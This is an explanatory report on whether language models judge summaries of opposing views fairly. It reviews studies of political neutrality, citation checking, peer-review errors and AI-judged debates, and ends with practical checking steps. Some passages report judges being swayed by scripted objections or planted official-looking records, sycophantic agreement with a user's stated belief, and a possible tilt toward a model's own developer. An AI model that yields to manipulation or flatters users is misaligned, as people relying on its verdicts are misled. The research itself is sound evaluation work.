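A chatbot that avoids taking sides in conversation may still take sides when it has to judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* using ten sets of questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and public controversies.

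Five models each took four roles. As an answerer, a model gave its view on a question and could call the question debatable. For the next two roles, another copy of the model wrote two short texts, one for each side. In single ratings, the model scored each text from 0 to 10. In paired comparisons, it read both texts and picked a winner or called a tie. In debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie. The researchers varied the order of the two sides to limit position bias.

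The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on 100 controversies from the website ProCon, such as whether programmes for people brought to America illegally as children are good for the country. A model counted as neutral if it answered that the question is debatable, gave both sides the same score, or called a tie.

| Model | Answering | Single ratings | Paired comparisons | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
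| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 32% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 26% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 30% | 13% | 38% |

Neutrality in answering these questions clearly did not carry over to judging, though on other questions it sometimes did. For everyday moral conflicts from Reddit, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered neutrally 79% of the time and, when judging, gave equal scores 86% of the time.

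Radharapu and colleagues suggest that current training may create only "a facade of neutrality". Their figures don't quite show this, because the roles measure different things. Someone can think a question is debatable and still find one of two texts better argued. The judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so an impartial judge would seldom call a tie unless the texts were equally good. On average, the scores for the two sides differed by only 1.13 points out of 10.

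The neutral answers also depended partly on whether the prompt included an explicit neutral option. Without one, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on the ProCon questions and from 85% to 31% on questions where web pages give conflicting evidence.

Bias would be clearer if the same side won repeatedly, whoever argued for it. When the researchers replaced the texts with just "yes" and "no", GPT-4o called a tie on 98% of the ProCon questions. That suggests a position alone wasn't enough to win, although GPT-4o also gave such short answers very low marks, which left little room for a preference to appear. When judges assessed debates between other models, they called ties about as often as before. Radharapu and colleagues infer that a judge has a stance of its own, but a similar rate of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates.

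In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured how often the same side won. They first asked OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. The models then debated each other, sometimes for their own answers and sometimes against them, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

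Haiku judged each question 8 to 24 times, depending on the format, and tended to choose the same side each time. Agreement was 85.9% when the debaters took turns, 84.5% when they wrote simultaneously, and 77.7% when a single model made a case and answered Haiku's questions. If these figures are the share of verdicts for whichever side won more often, coin flips would have produced about 58% to 64%.

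Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its verdicts. That is plausible, but they never measured Haiku's beliefs. Some of the dilemmas also had a fairly obvious answer, so a judge with no opinion might have kept choosing the same side because that side had the stronger case.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own prior answers. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that Haiku, the judge, often favored the same answers as the debaters, since chatbots are trained on similar material. In that case, a debater arguing for its own answer would often have been arguing for the judge's answer too.

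GPT-5-chat then compared individual arguments that the same debating model had written for and against its own belief. It tended to prefer the arguments against the belief, especially for clarity and relevance, although a different judge had found that side less persuasive in debates. A judge's opinions may matter more when it decides who is right than when it decides which argument is clearer. This is only a guess, because the two tasks used different judges and nobody measured either judge's beliefs.

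These experiments give some reason to think that models favour arguments they agree with, but none shows that a political lean is the cause. The models used as judges are also old by late-2026 standards.

### Do models misjudge summaries of the other side?

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether models judge summaries less accurately when they disagree with the position. Such a test would need equally distorted summaries of left-wing and right-wing texts and compare how often a judge missed the distortions on each side. Ri and colleagues deliberately added faults to summaries of left-leaning and right-leaning texts, and those summaries could be a starting point.

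The closest evidence comes from tests in which models judged political texts or their sources. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models read the headline and opening paragraph of 1,063 news articles and place each one on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The models were much better at identifying far-left articles than far-right ones, but the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. In the result closest to significance (*p* = 0.066), the more culturally progressive models had a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

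That is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all the models leaned left. The comparison could easily have missed an effect of that leaning, and it could not detect a bias that all the models shared. The official labels also described each outlet's politics rather than the individual article's, so a model that called a right-wing outlet's weather report neutral would have been marked wrong.

Models seem to share a tendency to see balanced text as slightly left-wing. Sakhawat's models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the official labels on average. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three model judges gave a clearly left-leaning text an average score of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5, which is on the left of the scale. That test used only one balanced text, however, and the text may really have leaned slightly left. Partisan people often make the opposite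 mistake, like the left-wing respondents who thought the BBC leaned right.

*PoliticsBench* used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because their own answers differed politically. They still agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, so their political differences apparently had little effect on the scores.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) gives more cause for concern. It compared three older models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, which assesses outlets' reliability. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. A model judge that has both a summary and its source shouldn't need to rely on anyone's reputation, but it might if the user mentions where the texts came from.

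A model may also judge one side less accurately because it is less familiar with how that side writes. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured how well ten models could predict the words in different parties' texts across 37 languages. The models consistently predicted social-democratic texts better than far-left, far-right and nationalist ones. They also tended to translate a party's texts less well when those texts were harder to predict. If the same pattern holds for judging summaries, models would judge summaries of far-left and nationalist positions less accurately than summaries of social-democratic ones. The cause would be unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, so telling the model to be impartial probably wouldn't help.

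Hiding whose side a model is judging is one way to test it for bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to judge whether other models treated two countries differently in political conflicts. Hiding the countries' identities changed Claude's scores only slightly, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, ranked the models consistently with Claude. People who use a model to judge summaries can hide party names in the same way. This will work less well when the argument itself reveals the side, as a call for permanent rent caps probably would.

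### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers have political as well as practical reasons to show that their chatbots are neutral. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that an American executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, although it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about its neutrality to the campaign against "woke" AI.

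OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month apart, both use a model judge for the main scoring.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with opposing political perspectives in each pair | About 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic |
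| What the judge scores | Whether both sides get equally good help, whether answers mention opposing views, and refusals | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions, one-sided coverage, and refusals |
| Main judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Models tested | Two from Anthropic, four from other companies | Four from OpenAI |

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a model would score poorly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These scores are not entirely comparable because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, which ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions.

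OpenAI's test rates bias from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts moved models further from neutrality than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Few of the prompts behind those responses are politically slanted, so the estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles disputes.

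Each company graded its products mainly with its own model. Anthropic checked some of the scores with other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both rated for even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human raters. The two models could still share a political bias despite this agreement.

GPT-5 and Claude also disagreed about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failures.

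*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of any one judge's politics by taking a majority vote among three models, from developers in China, Europe and the United States. The vote can outweigh a political lean that only one model has, but not one that most of them share.

The newer information is more limited. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises*, Anthropic reported before the 2026 American midterm elections that its latest models scored 95% and 96% in tests of how evenly they handle political prompts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum.

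These tests all examine what a chatbot writes, and none involves judging a summary. Radharapu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a model that answers neutrally will judge neutrally.

### What counts as neutral?

Anthropic defines neutrality as equal treatment in its paired-prompt test, which makes testing easier because nobody has to decide which side is right. But equal treatment can mislead when the evidence strongly favors one side. Radharapu and colleagues' collection of questions without a consensus includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" A model that calls this debatable treats both answers equally, but many people would say it misrepresents the evidence. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions belong in the collection.

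Neutrality could instead mean giving each view as much weight as the evidence supports, but a model with a political lean may weigh the evidence in its own side's favour. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines the two ideas. Under it, models should be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage similarly applies only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints. Neither rule specifies who decides whether a consensus exists or a viewpoint is legitimate.

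Another option is to ask whether each side accepts the result. Under the constitution, people of every political persuasion should "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Anthropic's 2025 post adds that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test. The word "rightly" matters because people sometimes reject fair descriptions of their views. Acceptance therefore can't be the whole standard, since someone must decide when a complaint is mistaken.

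Researchers sometimes mix these meanings in one prompt. Huang and colleagues told a model judge to prefer political summaries that represent all parties equally and also match the balance of the source. Those aims can conflict, and the verdict alone won't show which aim the judge followed.

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower meaning of neutrality. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, scores a summary from 1 to 5 on whether it endorses partisan views. The study leaves a check by human experts to future work. A summary that invented an opponent's view could still get the top score if it didn't endorse that view. The study rates invented details on a separate scale, so someone who asks only for a "neutrality" score would not get that rating.

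Much of this disagreement matters less when the task is to judge a summary of one person's position, because the source is the standard. *Polistemics* (2026) uses this standard to test how models report the positions of German and Dutch parties. It marks a model down for inventing, distorting or omitting parts of a position, and for adding bias or softening a party's rhetoric, so a bland version of an angry manifesto doesn't count as neutral. The model judges answer only descriptive yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text adds unsupported claims, not whether the party is right. Fixed rules turn their answers into scores.

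A judge using such a system can still be biased if it is stricter with one side. If it counts dropping "most" from the columnist's "most studies find" as a distortion, it has to do the same when "most" is dropped from a tenants' group's claim about the benefits of rent control.

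## Can a model referee a dispute between experts?

A model judge can compare a summary of an opinion column with the whole text, because the column is short and uses ordinary words. But suppose two economists have argued about rent control for twenty years in papers, replies and lectures. Someone might ask a model whether one economist describes the other's view fairly, or which of them is right. The first question depends on what the other economist wrote and the second on what rent control does, so answering one doesn't answer the other.

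### Terms, assumptions and changes of mind

Experts often use the same word for different things. One economist may use "housing supply" to mean the number of homes built each year, while another uses it to mean the number available to rent. A summary that repeats the phrase word for word can still mislead readers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model judge has to choose one interpretation of the terms in its instructions, such as "novel" or "harmful", even where people reasonably disagree about them. Technical terms in the disputed texts probably cause the same problem, and the person who asked for the judgment may never learn which meaning the model used.

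Experts also leave out assumptions that their colleagues share. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who said that their work includes making implicit assumptions explicit and noticing ambiguous terms. They valued discussion partners who listen charitably but also push back. None thought that the models of the time could reliably help with this work, and some called them "bland" or "cowardly". These opinions are about models as old as GPT-4, but blandness or cowardice would be a problem in any referee, because a polite comment on the merits of both sides won't reveal that they mean different things by "supply".

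Experts change their minds. If an economist opposed all rent caps in 2005 and accepted short ones in 2020, a critic can quote the 2005 paper accurately and still misreport the economist's current view. A model judging the dispute would need both papers and their dates, but a user who is party to the dispute may supply only the older paper.

### Did the reviewer misread the paper?

Peer review is the closest real test. Expert reviewers list a paper's weaknesses and question its authors, and they sometimes criticise the paper for something it doesn't say. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect such mistakes. Fifteen graduate students rated 657 criticisms and questions from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They judged that 15.2% of the criticisms were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the paper already answered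 26.4% of the questions.

Eight models then rated the same points after reading the papers. Their agreement with the students' final ratings, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. The students also found the task hard, and the median group of three had an agreement of 0.49 on a similar measure.

The table shows how well four of the models identified the faulty points. The F1 score combines the share of a model's flags that were correct with the share of faulty points it caught, and a perfect score is 1. A model that flagged every question would have scored about 0.42 on questions.

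| Model | Questions | Criticisms with reasons | Criticisms without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Criticisms without reasons were the hardest to assess, partly because many expressed a value judgment. A remark such as "the experiments are too limited" gives a judge little to check against the paper.

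When a criticism gave reasons, a model wrote out the premises, including unstated ones, and a logic program checked that the conclusion followed from them. The students then decided whether each premise was true and chose whether to check it against the paper, the work the paper cites or their own knowledge. This choice helps to separate misreading the authors from being wrong about the subject. GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with this method. Some of the improvement may come from clearer human ratings, because the students based their verdicts on the same premises.

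Claude Sonnet 4's kappa rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.42, when it also read the authors' replies to the reviews. Stronger models might do better than any of these, since the researchers avoided reasoning models and gave the judges no figures or appendices.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) created a larger test by having a model insert false claims about a paper into human-written reviews of it. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a long critique contains any misrepresentation may therefore get a "yes" almost regardless of whether it does. GPT-5.2 did much better when it judged one sentence at a time.

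Training on altered reviews helped, and a version of Qwen3-32B trained this way classified 90% of whole reviews correctly. The researchers also tested a version of it on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20 but also flagged 22% of the rest, so most of its flags were false alarms (roughly 250).

Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. It could make the same mistake with a critic who accurately reports an opponent's extreme statement.

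### Does the citation match its source?

Experts also describe one another's work in citations, often in half a sentence. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that later papers widely cited as evidence that opioids carried a low risk of addiction. The letter is a standard example of a real source that other authors misrepresented.

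In one test, three experts labelled 1,444 citations from information science. A citation had a minor error if it went further than its source, for example by overgeneralising. It had a major error if the source didn't discuss the claim, contradicted it or gave different figures. Agreement among the experts was far higher (kappa 0.75) than among Zamaraeva's coders of straw men. The citation experts could consult the source and had detailed definitions of each error, which probably explains much of the difference.

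Nine language models then labelled 144 of the citations. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for the three labels, and the results depended heavily on which passages of the source a model received:

| How the passages were chosen | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A model searched with the original citing sentence | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| A model searched with a rewritten sentence | 0.69 | 0.47 |
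| People chose them and rewrote the sentence | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A model rewrote sentences by keeping only the part the source was supposed to support, making "The study" the subject and joining separate points with "and". Searching with the rewritten sentences found 64% of the relevant passages, compared with 50% for the originals. Giving the judge better passages improved its verdicts far more than giving it rewritten sentences.

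The search covered only one paper at a time. Finding the relevant passage in an economist's twenty years of publications could easily be harder than judging it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly even when people chose the passages, so giving a weak model good evidence isn't enough.

### When the model remembers another version

If an expert is famous, a model's training data probably includes textbook accounts and rivals' descriptions of the expert's view. The model may then judge a summary against its training data instead of the text in the prompt.

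*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simpler task. Thirteen models judged whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. In some cases, the researchers replaced the correct reference with a false one, so a judge following its instructions should have accepted the matching false answer. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Its most serious error was rejecting answers that matched the reference. Detailed instructions and examples did not solve the problem.

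GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's fell by 49 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 14. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, but these results suggest that the better reasoning models mostly avoid it, at least for short answers. A conflict between a summary and a long paper is harder to detect. An older model might reject an accurate summary of the economist's 2020 paper because it learned the 2005 view in training, and a newer one might occasionally do the same.

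Including a second-hand account in the prompt can also do harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the original article made it more accurate, but most of this gain disappeared when the prompt also included a second-hand reference text. The judge relied mainly on the reference, and when given only the reference, it marked correct sentences as wrong. So an asker who has the economist's own paper should probably leave out the textbook's account of it.

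### Robin Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson wants models to judge who is right about policy. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, Hanson argues that conventional wisdom about a policy often conflicts with details that experts know, but that people accuse experts who say so of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional wisdom when someone simply asks about a policy. But they also know most of the conflicting details, and Hanson thinks people are less likely to accuse them of bias. They just don't notice the conflict until someone points it out. The draft procedure gives two debaters the chance to do that:

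1. The organisers choose a policy claim, two debaters and a model to judge.
2. The debaters and the model each write an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. By a deadline, each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources.
4. The model responds to both analyses and states its new position.
5. The debaters reply and the model revises its position, twice more. Its last position is the verdict.

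Hanson expects three rounds to be enough to get the model to address the conflicts, so that its verdict depends more on expert knowledge and less on conventional wisdom. The participants might also agree on a framework for the model to use, such as economic efficiency. That would avoid argument about aims, but it could settle part of the dispute in advance. Someone who supports rent control mainly to let tenants stay in their homes might not accept efficiency as the test.

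One of Hanson's readers objected that models are so easy to manipulate that the debate would become a contest of "magic phrases". Another replied that all sides already accuse models of bias, and that nobody can refute the accusation because nobody can trace how a model reaches its verdict. A third predicted that whoever spoke last would have a major advantage.

Manipulation is a serious worry because the procedure treats each change in the model's position as a response to evidence. In *Jagged Judges*, scripted objections alone changed many verdicts. The model would also have to notice when a debater misreports an expert source, and the citation tests suggest it would sometimes fail. Hanson doesn't report a trial of the procedure, so the best evidence about it comes from experiments on other kinds of debate.

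### How well do models judge debates?

In some of these experiments, models judge how good an argument is rather than whether its conclusion is true. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) used 631 speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 600 words. Human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older software wrote or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side, and 23 models then did the same.

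Several of the larger models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a very early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Someone using a model to compare two experts' arguments may therefore learn more from its ranking than from its score for either one.

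Models can disagree with one another about rankings. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rank the arguments in 300 debates written by other models. On average, two judges disagreed on the order of about a third of all argument pairs, compared with the half expected from random rankings.

Misra and colleagues then asked each judge a narrower question about every pair: how strongly does this argument attack that one? A fixed formula turned the answers into a ranking. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program recalculates the following until the numbers settle:

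strength = (1 + 0.6 × support from defenders) / (1 + pressure from attackers)

An argument defends another by attacking its attacker. Each attacker or defender counts according to its own strength and how directly it bears on the argument. Suppose one economist argues that rent caps protect sitting tenants. A second economist objects that landlords will sell and evict them, and the first replies that the law forbids such evictions. Each argument starts with a strength of 1. If both attacks have full force, the reply stays at 1 and the objection falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the reply's defence counts for 0.6, the original argument ends at (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07. Without the reply, it would have fallen to 0.5.

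With this method, judges disagreed about the order of only 19% of pairs. Simply explaining what counted as a strong argument had worked much less well. It helped slightly in one type of debate, but in the other it made the judges' rankings almost unrelated.

More agreement doesn't mean more accuracy, however. The formula doesn't account for whether the reply about evictions is true, and its scores did not correlate with human ratings of how convincing arguments were. It also has no separate check for straw men, so if a judge mistakes an objection to a distorted version of an argument for an objection to the real one, the real argument loses strength.

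Researchers can measure whether judges reach the right answer only if the debates are about questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 details. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

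| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The title is accurate about improvement but could mislead readers about who judged better. The researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the subject, while most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than every commercial model had been before it.

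To make the comparison closer, the researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. A model that sticks to a belief it was told to hold may only be following instructions, so these results are weak evidence that models resist correction.

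Hearing from only one side was worse than hearing from both. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions, people did not improve, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, which supports Hanson's choice of two debaters. Carro and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Hanson could meet the objection about the last speaker similarly by keeping both submissions secret until the deadline.

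Other studies also give mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used debates about Covid-19 and climate change. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, ordinary model judges 69.8%, and models playing the part of particular people 78.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge* used programming and logic problems, and found that debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. These were the most capable pairings, so newer models may make better use of debates than older ones.

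These experiments cover questions whose answers somebody could look up or compute. When experts still disagree after years of research, there may be no accepted answer to test a model against, so researchers can only compare the model with other experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared model and expert judgments of the quality of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 chose the same report as the majority of five experts in 8 of 10 pairs. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

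### Chatbots as third parties in online arguments

People already use chatbots to referee online arguments, with much less structure than Hanson proposes. In one forum dispute, a writer whose post had been poorly received published ChatGPT's evaluation of the discussion. It criticised an opponent for calling the writer's response a "thoughtless kneejerk reaction", but the opponent had actually used those words sarcastically about their own comment. The opponent then gave the discussion to Claude 3.7, apparently without revealing which participant they were, and Claude sided with the opponent.

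Each party now had a chatbot's support. The exchange is little evidence of how the two models differ in general, since it is a single case and the prompts may have differed too. But readers could confirm ChatGPT's misrepresentation about the insult by rereading the thread, while they had no comparable way to check which participant had argued better.

In another forum discussion, about politics, one participant suggested asking Claude whether a second was open to changing their mind, and asked what the right response to an unwelcome answer would be. The second participant had Claude critique everyone involved. Claude found faults on all sides and called the suggestion to consult it slightly passive-aggressive. The second participant then left the discussion, so even a fairly balanced verdict didn't settle the argument.

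One forum user has urged people to stop treating Claude or ChatGPT as an objective third party, arguing that models absorb the internet's biases and that companies then train them further to suit their own purposes. Someone replied that a randomly chosen person would be more biased than ChatGPT. That may be true, but different people's biases partly offset one another, while a bias in a widely used chatbot skews many disputes in the same direction.

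Another participant observed that people cite Wikipedia for facts but chatbots for judgment calls. Asking a chatbot whether a summary is faithful is more like looking up a fact, because the chatbot can quote the passages behind its verdict. The user may have to take much more on trust when asking which expert is right.

The objection about companies is strongest when the dispute concerns AI, because the model's developer may be a party to it. The forum users disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that developers train models to refuse some requests but not to repeat the company's opinions, while another pointed out that companies work hard to prevent answers that would bring bad publicity. Neither offered a test, but a simple one would be to give a model the same dispute several times, changing only the company involved, and see whether it favors its own developer.

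## How should a model's verdict be tested and used?

Most precautions that make a model's verdict more trustworthy take an ordinary user only a few minutes. No one seems to have tested them together on summaries of an opponent's position, but experiments on related tasks support many of them separately.

Suppose that the columnist's critic has drafted two summaries of her passage on rent control:

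- Draft A: "She opposes rent control because it reduces new construction."
- Draft B: "She says most studies find that rent control reduces new construction, but she would support short caps to protect sitting tenants."

Draft B is better, but it leaves out "after a sudden shock". The critic could check the drafts like this:

1. Paste in the columnist's own words, including any exceptions she makes. Otherwise the model has to rely on the critic's account of her view, or on its own guesses.
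2. Start a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, and don't reveal who is asking or who wrote the drafts. A model can't favour the asker's side if it can't tell which side that is.
3. Ask for the passage behind each objection. The critic can then check the objection instead of trusting it.
4. Ask which draft is fairer, then ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the winner changes, the model has no stable preference.
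5. Ask what the columnist would want to correct. This may reveal problems of tone or emphasis that a check of separate claims misses.
6. Show the summary to the columnist, if possible. The model can only predict her reaction, and she may have meant something her text doesn't make clear.

For the third step, the critic might write:

> Here are a column and a summary of it. List each claim and qualification in the column, and say whether the summary keeps, changes or omits it. Then list anything the summary adds. Quote the column for each objection. If nothing is wrong, say so.

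A good answer about Draft B would quote the phrase "after a sudden shock" and state that the summary omits it. The critic can quickly confirm the omission and add the phrase.

### Why these steps help

Giving the model the original text probably matters most. In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), three small models judged short factual claims, some of which had a wrong number. A majority of the three accepted 42.7% of the false claims without a source text and none with one. This was an easy test, because the source directly contradicted each false number, but it shows how much a model can miss when it works from memory.

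If the source is very long, an extract may be enough for finding false claims. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. But an extract chosen this way could leave out an exception that the summary dropped. The sentence nearest to "She opposes rent control" is the columnist's first, and her exception is in the second.

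A model's verdict can become less reliable if other material in the prompt seems to confirm that the summary is fair. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given only the texts, but just one when the prompt also included an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to 9. This is another reason to leave out remarks such as "my editor has already checked this".

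Christian and Mazor found that hiding the asker's side works better than telling the model to ignore it. Models also agree with mistaken opinions more often after "I believe" than after "They believe", according to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025). Reversing the order is still worthwhile with fairly strong models, since one of the better judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

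Some automated fact-checkers require a passage for each verdict. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge has identified a passage that supports that verdict, with a confidence of at least 0.6. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". A user can apply the same rule by hand and disregard any objection that doesn't cite a passage.

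It also helps to identify what is wrong with an unsupported claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical answers, instructs its judge to distinguish claims that overstate a point in the source from claims that add a new one. "It reduces new construction" overstates what the columnist wrote, because she attributed the finding to most studies, whereas an invented motive is an addition. An editor can usually correct an overstatement by restoring a qualifier but has to delete an addition.

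### Asking for the other side's reply

A writer on an online forum suggests that when a model already knows a user's opinion, the user should ask it how a smart, knowledgeable person who disagreed would reply. The writer had been criticising surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Claude defended the surveys at first, then gave way. The writer asked how a researcher who still defended them would respond, and the answer changed the writer's mind on some points. After more criticism, the same request produced further arguments that the writer found convincing.

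This is one person's experience, but the method is easy to adapt. If a chatbot approves Draft B, the critic can ask it what an informed person who thought the draft unfair would say. Such a person might well point out that the draft omits the words about a sudden shock.

However, the prompt implies that somebody disagrees, so a model will probably find an objection even to a perfect summary. Asking what the columnist would correct has the same weakness, since a model might predict that she would want the steelman's extra argument about builders. These questions can help find possible faults, but the critic has to check each fault against the column.

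### Planting known distortions

An editor or forum moderator who uses the same prompt many times can measure how often the model gives wrong verdicts. They can collect fair summaries, make copies that each contain one deliberate distortion, and see which originals and copies the model flags.

| Version | Summary | Fault the judge should name |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | "She notes that most studies find rent control reduces new construction, but she would support short caps after a sudden shock to protect sitting tenants." | None |
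| Dropped exception | "She notes that most studies find rent control reduces new construction." | It omits her support for short caps |
| Exaggerated claim | The fair version, with "all studies" instead of "most studies" | She wrote "most" |
| Invented motive | The fair version, beginning "Out of sympathy for developers, she notes" | She gives no such motive |

The fair versions matter as much as the distorted ones, because a judge that objects to everything will catch every distortion. In a pilot study, Shah and colleagues found a model that flagged almost every citation of an old standard, even when the question was about a date before the replacement existed and the citation was correct. That model would have scored very well if it had been tested only on faulty answers.

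They also counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. If a judge rejects the version with the invented motive because it is "too brief", that should count as a miss.

The distortions need to be made carefully. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark built from the work of AI research assistants, kept each planted error small, plausible and confined to one place, so that a judge couldn't detect it from a change in style. Two people then confirmed that the altered version contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. The best judges scored the original above the altered version in fewer than 55% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so this result is better than it sounds, but the errors were clearly hard to find.

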